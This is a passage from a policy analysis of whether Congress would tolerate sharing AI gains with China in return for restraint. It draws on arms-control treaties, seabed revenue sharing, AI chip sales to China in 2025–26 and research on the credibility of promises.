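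American importers, exporters and investors lobbied hard for this trade, and no comparable group cared about oil for North Korea. The rules also favoured the trade, because the waiver continued unless two-thirds of both houses opposed the president, while the oil stopped unless both houses voted to pay for it. A sharing agreement could use a similar rule, with benefits continuing each year unless Congress voted to stop them. This rule would suit model licences or tariff cuts better than cash, because the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate public money.

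### Sharing the wealth of the seabed

The 1982 Law of the Sea convention is probably the closest precedent for sharing both revenue and technology. It treated deep-seabed minerals as the common property of humanity and created an international authority to license mining. Companies would have had to pay the authority, offer it half of the area they had explored, and sell mining technology on commercial terms to the authority's own mining company. President Reagan refused to sign, mainly because of these provisions.

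Other governments wanted the United States to join the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 1994 they agreed to drop the requirement to sell technology and to give Washington more influence over the International Seabed Authority's decisions. Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that year. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. Supporters tried again in 2012, with help from the navy, oil companies and the US Chamber of Commerce, but failed after 34 Republican senators, the minimum needed to defeat it, declared their opposition.

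By then opponents were focusing on another revenue-sharing provision. A country that drills for oil on its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay the authority a share of what it produces, starting at 1% in the sixth year and rising to 7% in the twelfth. Critics called this a foreign tax on Americans and said the money could reach corrupt or hostile governments.

The seabed precedent suggests that a fixed share of AI profits would struggle in Congress. The illustrative 5% share for China falls within the same range as the seabed payments, but it would involve far more money and go to the country that worries Congress most. Even support from business and the military was not enough to get the seabed convention approved. However, the convention would have required the United States to pay for rules that it could mostly follow, and benefit from, without joining. A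 sharing deal could buy Chinese restraint, which Americans could not get for free, but they would have to believe that the restraint was real.

### What arms-control treaties have cost at home

Senators who vote for an arms-control treaty accept limits on American power in return for promises they may doubt, although the United States does not usually pay the adversary. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), compares two such treaties signed by Republican presidents with two signed by Democrats. All four presidents sought support from military leaders and sceptical senators, but the Democrats had to give more in return for it.

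The Senate approved Nixon's 1972 agreements with the Soviet Union, known as SALT I, by 88–2. Nixon had promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, among other things, but he gave up very little by doing so. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway.

Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a more ambitious treaty than SALT I, in June 1979. Hawks already doubted his judgement because he had cancelled the B-1 bomber and talked about eliminating nuclear weapons. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to Munich. Senator Sam Nunn would support it only if Carter raised defence spending by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, rather than the 3% he had requested. Carter resisted at first, partly because liberal senators did not want arms control to bring a larger military budget, but in December he announced an increase of about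 4%.

Nunn was still not satisfied. The discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, before the Senate had voted. Carter then withdrew the treaty. Kreps and colleagues quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who judged that the Senate would have approved it if the vote had come in mid to late August. Both countries kept roughly to the treaty's limits until 1986, though it was never ratified.

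In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to cut deployed nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Some Democrats complained that the treaty had hardly any verification of its own, but the Senate approved it 95–0. Obama's New START treaty of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550, though it counted warheads differently, and had better inspections. When Obama submitted it to the Senate, he promised $80 billion over a decade to modernise nuclear weapons, and he raised this to about $85 billion after Republicans gained seats in the midterms. The Republican senator he had mainly been trying to persuade still opposed the treaty, but the Senate approved it 71–26, with support from thirteen Republicans, a third of those who voted. The treaty lasted until February 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

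In October 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear test explosions, by a vote of 48 to 51. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Clinton and many senators had asked for a delay, but Republican leaders held the vote after only a few days of debate. Bower (2008) notes that people regarded the result as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

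These two votes suggest how a Democratic president's treaty might do in a Senate like the new one. If all 56 Democrats and a third of the Republicans voted for it, the Republican share that backed New START, it would get 70 or 71 votes and pass. If only 7% of the Republicans did, as with the test ban, it would get 59 and fail. It would need a quarter of the Republicans, and their votes would probably be hard to get for a treaty that also sent money to China.

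### Why a hawk can get a deal more cheaply

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how politicians value military spending. Let *m* be the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, *f* the rival's share, and *g* how much a politician cares about international influence compared with spending at home. The politician's satisfaction is:

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

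Suppose the United States spends 15% of its resources on the military and its rival spends 10%. A treaty would reduce these shares to 10% and 5%. Suppose also that a dovish president has a *g* of 0.4 and a hawkish one has a *g* of 0.9.

| Outcome | Dove's satisfaction | Hawk's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| Treaty, and the rival complies | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Treaty, and the rival cheats | 1.10 | 1.35 |

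A hawkish president would sign a treaty only if the rival seemed likely to comply, so senators can treat the signature as evidence about the rival. A dovish president is slightly better off signing even if the rival cheats, because a dove wanted to cut military spending anyway. Senators who know less than the president about the rival's conduct therefore have more reason to doubt a dove's treaty.

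A president can address these doubts by winning the endorsement of a well-informed senator whom others trust on defence. The endorsement can be informative even if the president has to buy it with a side payment. Suppose the senator would want defence programmes worth 10 to endorse a safe treaty that cuts a little too deeply, and programmes worth 40 to endorse a dangerous one. If the senator settles for 12, colleagues can conclude that the treaty is probably safe. If the endorsement takes 45, they have reason to suspect that the treaty is dangerous.

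A president who wanted to share AI gains could win support in the same way, perhaps by spending more on military AI or on the cyber units that would carry out sabotage. Combining the two policies could help both in Congress, because it would give hawks the threat they want while giving advocates of sharing a deal. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the defence increases that Carter and Obama offered to win support, but Beijing might well object to an American military AI programme, since the deal is supposed to reduce its fear of falling permanently behind in AI.

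An agreement to share AI gains might also require more side payments than nuclear arms control did. Few interest groups take part in debates over arms control, according to Kreps and colleagues, but trade policy attracts many, and each may want something. AI companies, chipmakers and trade unions would all try to influence a sharing agreement. Members of Congress would hear more from outside experts, which would reduce the president's information advantage.

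Voters seem to trust hawks more as well. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, found in survey experiments that a hawkish leader is better placed at home than a dovish one to begin reconciling with an enemy. People were more confident in the policy when a hawk pursued it and tended to regard a hawk who sought peace as a moderate. The hawk kept the advantage even if the attempt failed. This matters for a policy that would take years to show results, although people in an experiment do not hear a hawk's own party complain of betrayal.

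*Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) argues that hawks who make peaceful gestures may have problems abroad that offset their advantage at home. Chinese leaders could reasonably distrust an offer to share AI gains from a president who had spent years trying to hold China back. To convince them, a hawk might have to offer more than a dove would, and would then need more support in Congress.

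Trump should benefit from the hawk's advantage to some extent, but by July 2026 he had not persuaded most of his own movement to prefer cooperation with China. The advantage may also be smaller than the record of Republican presidents suggests. Bush's warhead treaty required less of both sides than SALT II did, and relations with Russia were good when he signed it. Two pairs of treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effects of the terms and the state of relations, though the comparison with New START is fairly close.

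Partisanship makes all this harder, particularly for Democratic presidents. A senator who opposes a deal in order to deny the president a success behaves much like a sincere hawk and may demand equally large concessions to change sides. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents to respond by avoiding ratification more often, which would spare them the side payments but leave their deals easier to cancel.

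### What the lasting deals had in common

| Deal | What the adversary received | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar in Russia | Help with destroying and securing weapons | More than 20 years |
| Low tariffs for China | Access to the American market | 20 years of yearly renewals, then permanent status |
| Agreed Framework | Oil, and reactors that nobody finished | 8 years |
| Iran nuclear agreement | Relief from sanctions | Less than 3 years |
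| Soviet trade agreement of 1972 | Low tariffs, which never took effect | A little over 2 years |

Some Americans benefited from the two longest-lasting deals and would have noticed if those deals had ended. Contractors earned money from Nunn–Lugar, and many companies depended on trade with China. The Agreed Framework had few such supporters and relied heavily on the White House. This strengthens the case for giving American firms a stake in an AI deal from the start.

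Nunn–Lugar's narrow purpose also helped it win support. Senators could back it without believing that the Soviet Union deserved help, because the money would destroy weapons that might otherwise threaten Americans. Warheads are also easy to count, whereas a halted training run leaves nothing to show voters. An AI agreement might therefore win support more easily if it began with something inspectors could photograph, such as disconnected chips.

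Support from both parties mattered most when the presidency changed hands. Nunn–Lugar had a sponsor from each party and lasted under four presidents. The Iran agreement had almost no Republican support, and the next Republican president withdrew from it in his second year. Prominent sponsors were not always enough, however. Lugar also supported the Law of the Sea convention, which the Senate never approved.

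Small sums are easier to protect, but they are not always safe. Nunn–Lugar began with less than 0.2% of the defence budget and lasted, while the oil for North Korea cost even less and its funding was in danger almost every year. A payment of $50 billion a year would be far larger than either, and none of these cases suggests that Congress would approve one.

### Deals that never reached a vote

Congress is less willing to approve arms agreements than its voting record suggests. Kreps and colleagues list 15 nuclear and other arms agreements with Moscow since 1945. Of these, 14 reached a vote and 13 were approved, or 93% of those voted on. But presidents usually count votes before they submit a treaty, and often before they agree to its terms. Suppose they had considered 30 agreements, of which Congress would have approved 13, and had dropped 16 of the other 17 because they expected them to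 fail. Congress would still have approved 93% of the agreements it voted on, but it would have accepted only 43% of those the presidents considered.

Some treaties are approved only years after they are signed, when political conditions have improved. Nixon signed a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, and the Senate approved it 98–0 in 1990, when the Cold War was ending. The 1999 vote on the comprehensive test ban was unusual because the treaty's opponents forced it, and the president knew he would probably lose.

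Comparisons between types of agreement have the same problem. Presidents tend to use executive agreements when they lack the votes for a treaty, as Obama did with Iran. Such deals may collapse sooner partly because they had less support to begin with, so the Iran agreement might not have lasted as a treaty either, even if 67 senators had somehow approved it.

Presidents tend not to ask for votes they expect to lose, and this selection probably affects sharing more than sabotage. They can prepare sabotage with money that Congress has already given to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, but a large transfer to China would need a new vote. If Trump sent a sharing treaty to the Senate in 2027, he would probably already have most of the 67 votes he needed, and the treaty would probably give China much less than advocates of sharing had wanted.

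## AI chip sales to China as a test

Neither the United States nor China has yet tried to trade AI benefits for restraint, so there is no direct evidence of how long Congress would tolerate such a trade. The closest case is the sale of American AI chips to China in 2025 and 2026, which let a rival gain from American technology. President Trump allowed the sales although most voters preferred a ban, and members of Congress spent more than a year trying to stop him.

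### How the sales came about

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for selling the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker ones that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration blocked the last of these, the H20, in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets.

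In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated it down to 15%. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging a fee for an export licence.

Trump went further on 8 December 2025, about five weeks after meeting President Xi in South Korea. He announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that Trump called the payment a tariff. It became an actual tariff in January 2026, when a proclamation taxed the chips, which are made in Taiwan, as they passed through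 the United States on their way to China. The Commerce Department began to review H200 applications case by case, and capped a company's shipments of a chip to China at half its US sales of that chip.

American officials approved chip sales to Chinese buyers around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Congress had not voted for the sales, but the president and the Commerce Department could allow them under existing law. That made them much easier to start than a programme that needed money from Congress.

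### Who defended the sales

Nvidia had the most obvious reason to defend the sales. In his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argued that America benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and can buy more of them than anyone else. He also warned that restrictions would help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). On this argument, Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its research.

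Lutnick put this more bluntly in July 2025, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Dependence would give Washington some influence, but only over future purchases, because chips already in Chinese data centres can run for years whatever Washington decides later.

Trump could also cite the revenue. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China in a year, the US government would collect $2.5 billion, or about $19 for each American household. That is less than 0.04% of a $7 trillion federal budget, but the arrangement let him say that China was paying America. Under the illustrative 5% sharing deal, each household would instead give up around $380.

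American technology companies did not all agree with Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips, backed a 2025 bill to give American customers priority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The firms that would gain from sales to China were therefore lobbying against some of their largest customers.

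### What Beijing did with the offer

At the end of July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in advanced chips, so a safeguard meant to make sales acceptable in Congress gave Beijing a reason to refuse them.

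Lutnick's remark about addiction had a similar effect. Chinese officials reportedly found it insulting, and they urged companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have brought the Treasury about $7.5 million. In Putnam's terms, Lutnick tried to enlarge the American win-set by promising voters that China would become dependent, but probably shrank the Chinese one.

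Beijing showed more interest in the H200 but did not allow unrestricted imports. Customs officers reportedly held up shipments in January 2026, and later that month the government approved a first batch for some large internet companies. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia had still made $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

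China nevertheless objected when Congress tried to restrict sales by law, condemning the proposed curbs in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the proposals would limit the machines that Chinese firms need to make their own chips. A government that doesn't want its companies to rely on Nvidia's products may also still want the option of buying them.

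Advocates of sharing should find this discouraging. China hesitated to buy H200s even though it did not have to promise anything about AI to get them. It would presumably ask for much more before halting an important AI programme. But Chinese companies had to pay for these chips, and China might accept free medicines or money more readily.

### How Congress lost in 2025

The first serious attempt to limit the sales was the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks with support from the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included it in the annual defence bill, which passed 77–20 in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill. Trump announced the H200 decision within days of the final text's release.

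Members of Congress kept voting for controls by large margins. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 42–2 to approve the AI Overwatch Act, introduced by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly endorsed a claim that the president's opponents were behind Mast's bill. Neither bill had become law when Trump went to Beijing in May.

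These votes show that a large majority can matter little if the president already has the power to act. Trump could have vetoed a separate bill to stop the sales, and 34 senators would have been enough to sustain his veto. Like low U.S. tariffs on Chinese goods in the 1990s, the sales would continue unless Congress acted to end them.

### The defence bill in 2026

Opponents of the sales therefore returned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senator Banks got his version of the Overwatch Act into the Senate text (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, and the two chambers had to agree on a final version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*,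 2026).

The chipmakers tried the same tactic as in 2025. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, and that Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table. Some conservatives agreed with the companies. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

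In November news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. He told senators that he had not thought she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, but accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

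The politics changed within days. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let three chip bills join the defence bill. It was the first time he had signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and his was the last approval the negotiators needed.

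| Bill | Main provisions as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months; restricts remote access; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
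| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines from Dutch and Japanese firms, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules |

As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said the chance could be as high as 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That estimate may be too low now that Scott has agreed.

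Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. Attaching the chip limits to a bill that most members want makes it much harder for the president to block them with a veto.

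The limits would still leave Trump some room to allow chip sales. If he signed them in late December, the minimum 18-month ban on Blackwell sales could end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. The ban would not cover the H200. Congress would have 30 days to object to H200 licences, but Trump could veto the objection if the procedure works like Congress's review of arms sales. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval.

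### The November rule on rented chips

The administration tightened chip controls itself while Congress was arguing. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese firms use remotely, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

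Trump may have hoped the rule would satisfy some of his critics, but Scott's decision two weeks later showed that it did not stop them.

Access to rented computing can be revoked, as in the safest kind of benefit sharing, so renting should be easier to defend than selling hardware outright. Yet the House voted 369–22 against it, and most critics called it a loophole, probably because nobody in Washington was supervising what Chinese customers did with the rented chips. An official programme could add monitoring, but its supporters would have to persuade members of Congress who had already decided that remote access was a way around the law.

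### "Selling out" more than appeasement

Opponents of the sales talked about military risk, smuggling and Nvidia's influence more than about appeasement. Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* of claiming to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. Warren summed up the three measures as no chips for China, no chipmaking equipment for China, and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States.

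The choice of words makes sense because Trump presented the sales as good business, not as a way to avoid a conflict. A president who shared AI gains to prevent a war would be much easier to accuse of appeasement, and critics could also accuse that president of selling out if any American company profited.

The attacks came from both parties. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democratic leaders held a news conference in September to press Trump over his dealings with Xi. Polls suggest that Democratic voters are more open than Republican voters to cooperation with China, but Democratic leaders in Congress saw a chance to attack a Republican president for being too soft. Democrats have promised more hearings on Nvidia when they take control of both houses in January.

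Republicans were also harsh on Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Katie Britt suggested his mistakes reflected arrogance, and that her party colleague Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. Trump had phoned Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and publicly supported him. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* quotes the Republican Thom Tillis saying that Lutnick's reluctance had led to "two more holds" on Commerce Department nominees. Senators could therefore make trouble for the people running the policy even when they could not stop the sales directly.

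### How far the comparison holds

In several ways the chip sales should have been easier to sustain than a sharing deal. American companies earned money from them, the Treasury was due a cut, and Trump needed neither a treaty nor a budget vote. He also had the advantage hawkish presidents usually have when dealing with an adversary. Even so, less than a year after the H200 decision, leaders of both houses had agreed to put limits into a bill he could hardly veto. If Congress would not tolerate selling chips to China, it seems unlikely to accept giving China something of similar value.

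That inference would be safe if a sale were easier to defend than sharing in every respect, but it isn't.

| | Chip sales | A sharing deal | Easier to defend at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Chinese companies | American taxpayers or firms | Chip sales |
| Action needed from Congress | None | Probably money every year | Chip sales |
| What China promises on AI | Nothing | Restraint | Sharing, if inspectors can check |
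| What China receives | Computing power for almost any use | Possibly medicines or limited access to models | Sharing |
| Who profits in America | Mainly Nvidia | Possibly many industries | Depends on the design |

Most important, the chip sales did not depend on a promise from China to limit its AI work, so a senator who wanted to end them did not have to worry that China would restart a dangerous project in response. Under a sharing deal, ending the benefits would also release China from its limits, and supporters could ask opponents what they would do next. This would be a serious argument, because North Korea restarted its reactor programme after the oil stopped, but it would persuade only members who believed that China had been keeping its side of the deal.

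Chips are also particularly hard to share, because they have military uses and nobody can take them back after delivery. Selling them in large numbers comes close to sharing power, so the dispute is better evidence about the politics of sharing power than of sharing medicines or cash. It suggests that Goldstein and Salib's plan to split computing power roughly equally would have almost no chance in the 2026 Congress. Even Huang, the best-known defender of the sales, told senators that America should always have access to more of the best chips than any other country.

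Nvidia's role complicates the lesson from older deals that American firms should have a stake. Nvidia was a very rich defender of chip sales and helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025. But because so much of the money went to one company, a scandal about one man could discredit the whole policy. A sharing deal would be safer if its profits went to many firms in different industries.

It is hard to say how much of the collapse was due to the scandal. The three measures were already candidates for the defence bill in July, four months before the scandal became public, so support for them did not depend on it. But negotiators had dropped a similar measure the year before under pressure from Nvidia and the White House, and Scott declared his support only after the scandal became public, so the companies might well have won again without it.

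A policy that has to last ten years can't count on avoiding a scandal of this size, though. Even if the chance of one were only 10% each year, the policy would have about a 65% chance of facing at least one over the decade. Chip sales, which had weak public support and no promise from China that supporters could cite, faced one within 16 months of the July 2025 reversal. A sharing deal would need enough defenders in both parties to survive the hearings after such a scandal.

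## Would voters hold a leader to a promise made to a rival?

Under a sharing deal, China would probably have to give something up before it received most of the gains. For example, it might halt a large training programme in 2027 in return for a share of American AI profits until 2037. If Washington stopped paying in 2030, China could not recover the lost years. Sharing therefore depends on believable promises, just as sabotage depends on believable threats. Voters could in theory make either believable by punishing a president who did not carry it out.

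*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a promise that would be even harder to believe. The United States would promise not to "trample" another country, meaning threaten its survival, even if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. This would not involve transferring money or technology, but it has the same weakness as a promise to share, because the United States would have to keep its word after becoming much stronger.

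### When breaking a promise starts to pay

A president can tie hands with a promise as well as with a threat, by making it so publicly that voters would notice a breach. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise holds only if:

*V* ≤ *m*

Here *V* is the gain from breaking the promise and *m* is the penalty. Suppose that ending a sharing deal in any year would do the president political damage worth 30. Keeping the benefits at home would be worth 10 in the first year, and this gain grows by 30% a year along with the AI industry. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that voters would mind, which halves the expected damage to 15.

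| Year | Gain from breaking the promise | Better choice if the penalty is 30 | Better choice if the penalty is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Keep it | Keep it |
| 3 | 17 | Keep it | Break it |
| 5 | 29 | Keep it | Break it |
| 6 | 37 | Break it | Break it |

Voters in this example care as much about honesty in year 6 as in year 1, but by then the reward for cheating exceeds the penalty. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. Chinese leaders could make the same calculation before signing, and would be unwise to halt anything they could not restart within five years.

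The penalty may also be much smaller than 30. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if doing so seemed to help the United States. Dropping a threat against China gives voters who dislike inconsistency a reason to object, and also those who dislike China, because China goes unpunished, whereas breaking a promise to China may please the second group. Trump campaigned against the Iran deal before he left it.

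Foreign governments could punish a breach by refusing to make later deals, but a country with a decisive advantage would hardly need those deals. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals, though that loss alone probably wouldn't make the promise believable.

Earlier research gives another reason for doubt. According to *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, audience costs make conflict less likely only when the main problem is that each side lacks information about the other, not when it is that one side cannot commit itself to future behaviour. A country that fears what its rival will do with a coming AI advantage has the second problem, even if it knows exactly what the rival wants today.

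### What happened when experimenters broke promises

In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy and colleagues tested how 2,226 Americans, recruited online in 2014, reacted to broken promises and broken threats. Respondents read that one foreign country had invaded another. If the president threatened to send troops and then sent them, 53% approved. If the president said the United States would stay out and then sent troops, 41% approved. Breaking the promise lowered approval by 12 points, compared with 22 points for an empty threat. In an experiment published in 2017, Kai Quek also found that people punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace.

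These penalties look less useful once the president offers an excuse. Some of Levy and colleagues' respondents read that the president had broken the promise because of new information that joining the conflict was in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Approval in this group was 51%, which reduced the penalty to 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patell and Guest worry about a similar case, in which a breach appears to benefit the United States. A president who wanted to stop sharing AI profits could usually find an expert to say that stopping was in the national interest.

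Voters may not penalize a leader for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) found that respondents again punished an empty threat, but were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who acted consistently. The original result may have depended on the political mood of 2014, or voters may care less about consistency than Levy and colleagues thought.

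Neither experiment closely matches a sharing deal. The president's statement was about staying out of a war between other countries, and nobody had given the United States anything in return for it. Some respondents may have thought it applied only for the time being. Voters might judge a leader more harshly for accepting China's restraint and then refusing to share the gains, or they might feel that China deserved the broken promise. Respondents in a proper test would need to know that the rival was China and what it had already done.

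There is better evidence that broken promises damage a country's reputation abroad. In a May 2024 survey experiment, 1,515 American adults read a hypothetical scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. The build-up was the same in every version, but only some participants were told that it broke the country's earlier commitment to peaceful development or military restraint. Learning this lowered the share who found the country's future commitments believable by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 points for Japan, though the drop for Japan was small enough to be due to chance.

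Americans in that experiment were judging foreign governments. If Chinese people react the same way, one American breach could make the next American offer much harder to defend in Beijing. But the respondents who learned of China's broken commitment were not clearly less willing to work with its government, so a damaged reputation need not end cooperation. The result also suggests that American voters would probably judge a suspected Chinese violation more harshly than an ally's, which would give a president who was tired of the sharing deal a reason to end it.

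The main question is whether Chinese leaders expect American voters to punish their own leader for breaking a promise. Takei and colleagues found that Americans expect a rival's public to punish its leader for an empty threat, but their study did not cover promises.

### Penalties that do not need angry voters

If a government cannot rely on voters, it might find another way to make its promise costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these costs by when a state incurs them and whether the amount depends on what the state does later. The examples here apply the scheme to a sharing deal.

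| | Same cost whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | *Sunk cost*: building a joint laboratory | *Reducible cost*: a deposit that comes back only if Washington keeps its word |
| **Paid later** | *Instalment cost*: years of upkeep for the laboratory | *Tied hands*: votes lost if Washington breaks its word |

Patell and Guest argue that sunk and instalment costs cannot show that a country that will gain a decisive advantage means well. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 40 to both a peaceful and an aggressive American government, but the aggressive one also expects to gain 60 by dominating China afterwards. The aggressive government would then give up as much as 100 to keep China calm. Both governments would give up 30, so Beijing would learn nothing from a sacrifice of that size. Only the aggressive government would give up 70,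 so a larger sacrifice could come from the government that China has most reason to fear.

Reducible costs are more promising because the state loses money only if it cheats. In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 Americans about an invented country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and varied the type and size of the cost. All four types made the threat more believable when the cost was 10 on a ten-point scale. At a cost of 2, only the reducible type did. That is encouraging because Congress would probably approve only a small deposit. But Quek tested threats, not promises, and a small deposit that convinced survey respondents would still not stop a president who stood to gain much more by cheating.

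### Deposits, stages and people with something to lose

An independent third party could hold the deposit, an arrangement known as *escrow*. In the earlier example, the gain from cheating in year 6 is 37 and the voters' penalty is 30, so a deposit of just over 7 would deter the president from cheating. By year 10 the gain is 106, and the deposit would have to be about 76. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the American economy. It could also consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though Congress seems unlikely to send the Declaration of Independence abroad.

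If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, the United States can also wait until then and cheat. Patell and Guest instead propose keeping a large number of American AI chips indefinitely in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could go on using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. An aggressive United States might take them back by force, but it would have to act before the host did. That risk matters less for sharing, because a government that only wanted to save money would be unlikely to raid a foreign data centre.

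Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept an arrangement like this today, and are not sure it should. The members of Congress who want to track every advanced chip sent abroad would be horrified. Once a deposit was in place, however, a president who wanted to leave the deal would have to explain a large and immediate loss, which voters could see much more easily than a slightly higher risk of war.

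The penalty could also be automatic. Under the Iran nuclear agreement, any participant could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A sharing deal could apply the same rule to a deposit, which would be forfeited unless the third party decided otherwise. But the penalty in the Iran agreement fell on the weaker side. To accept such a penalty themselves, Americans would need a good deal of confidence in whoever judged the evidence.

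Payment in stages needs no third party. Suppose each stage of Chinese restraint is worth 10 to the United States and costs China 6, and Washington then pays China 8. If Washington refuses to pay, China loses only 6 before it stops cooperating. The United States saves 8 once, but gives up the 2 that it would have gained from every later stage. With no fixed end to the deal, paying is worthwhile if:

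2*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 8

Here *δ*, the value of the next stage relative to this one, must be at least 0.8. A fixed end date would be a mistake because Washington would have no reason to pay for the last stage. China would therefore not carry out that stage, and the same reasoning would then undermine the stage before it.

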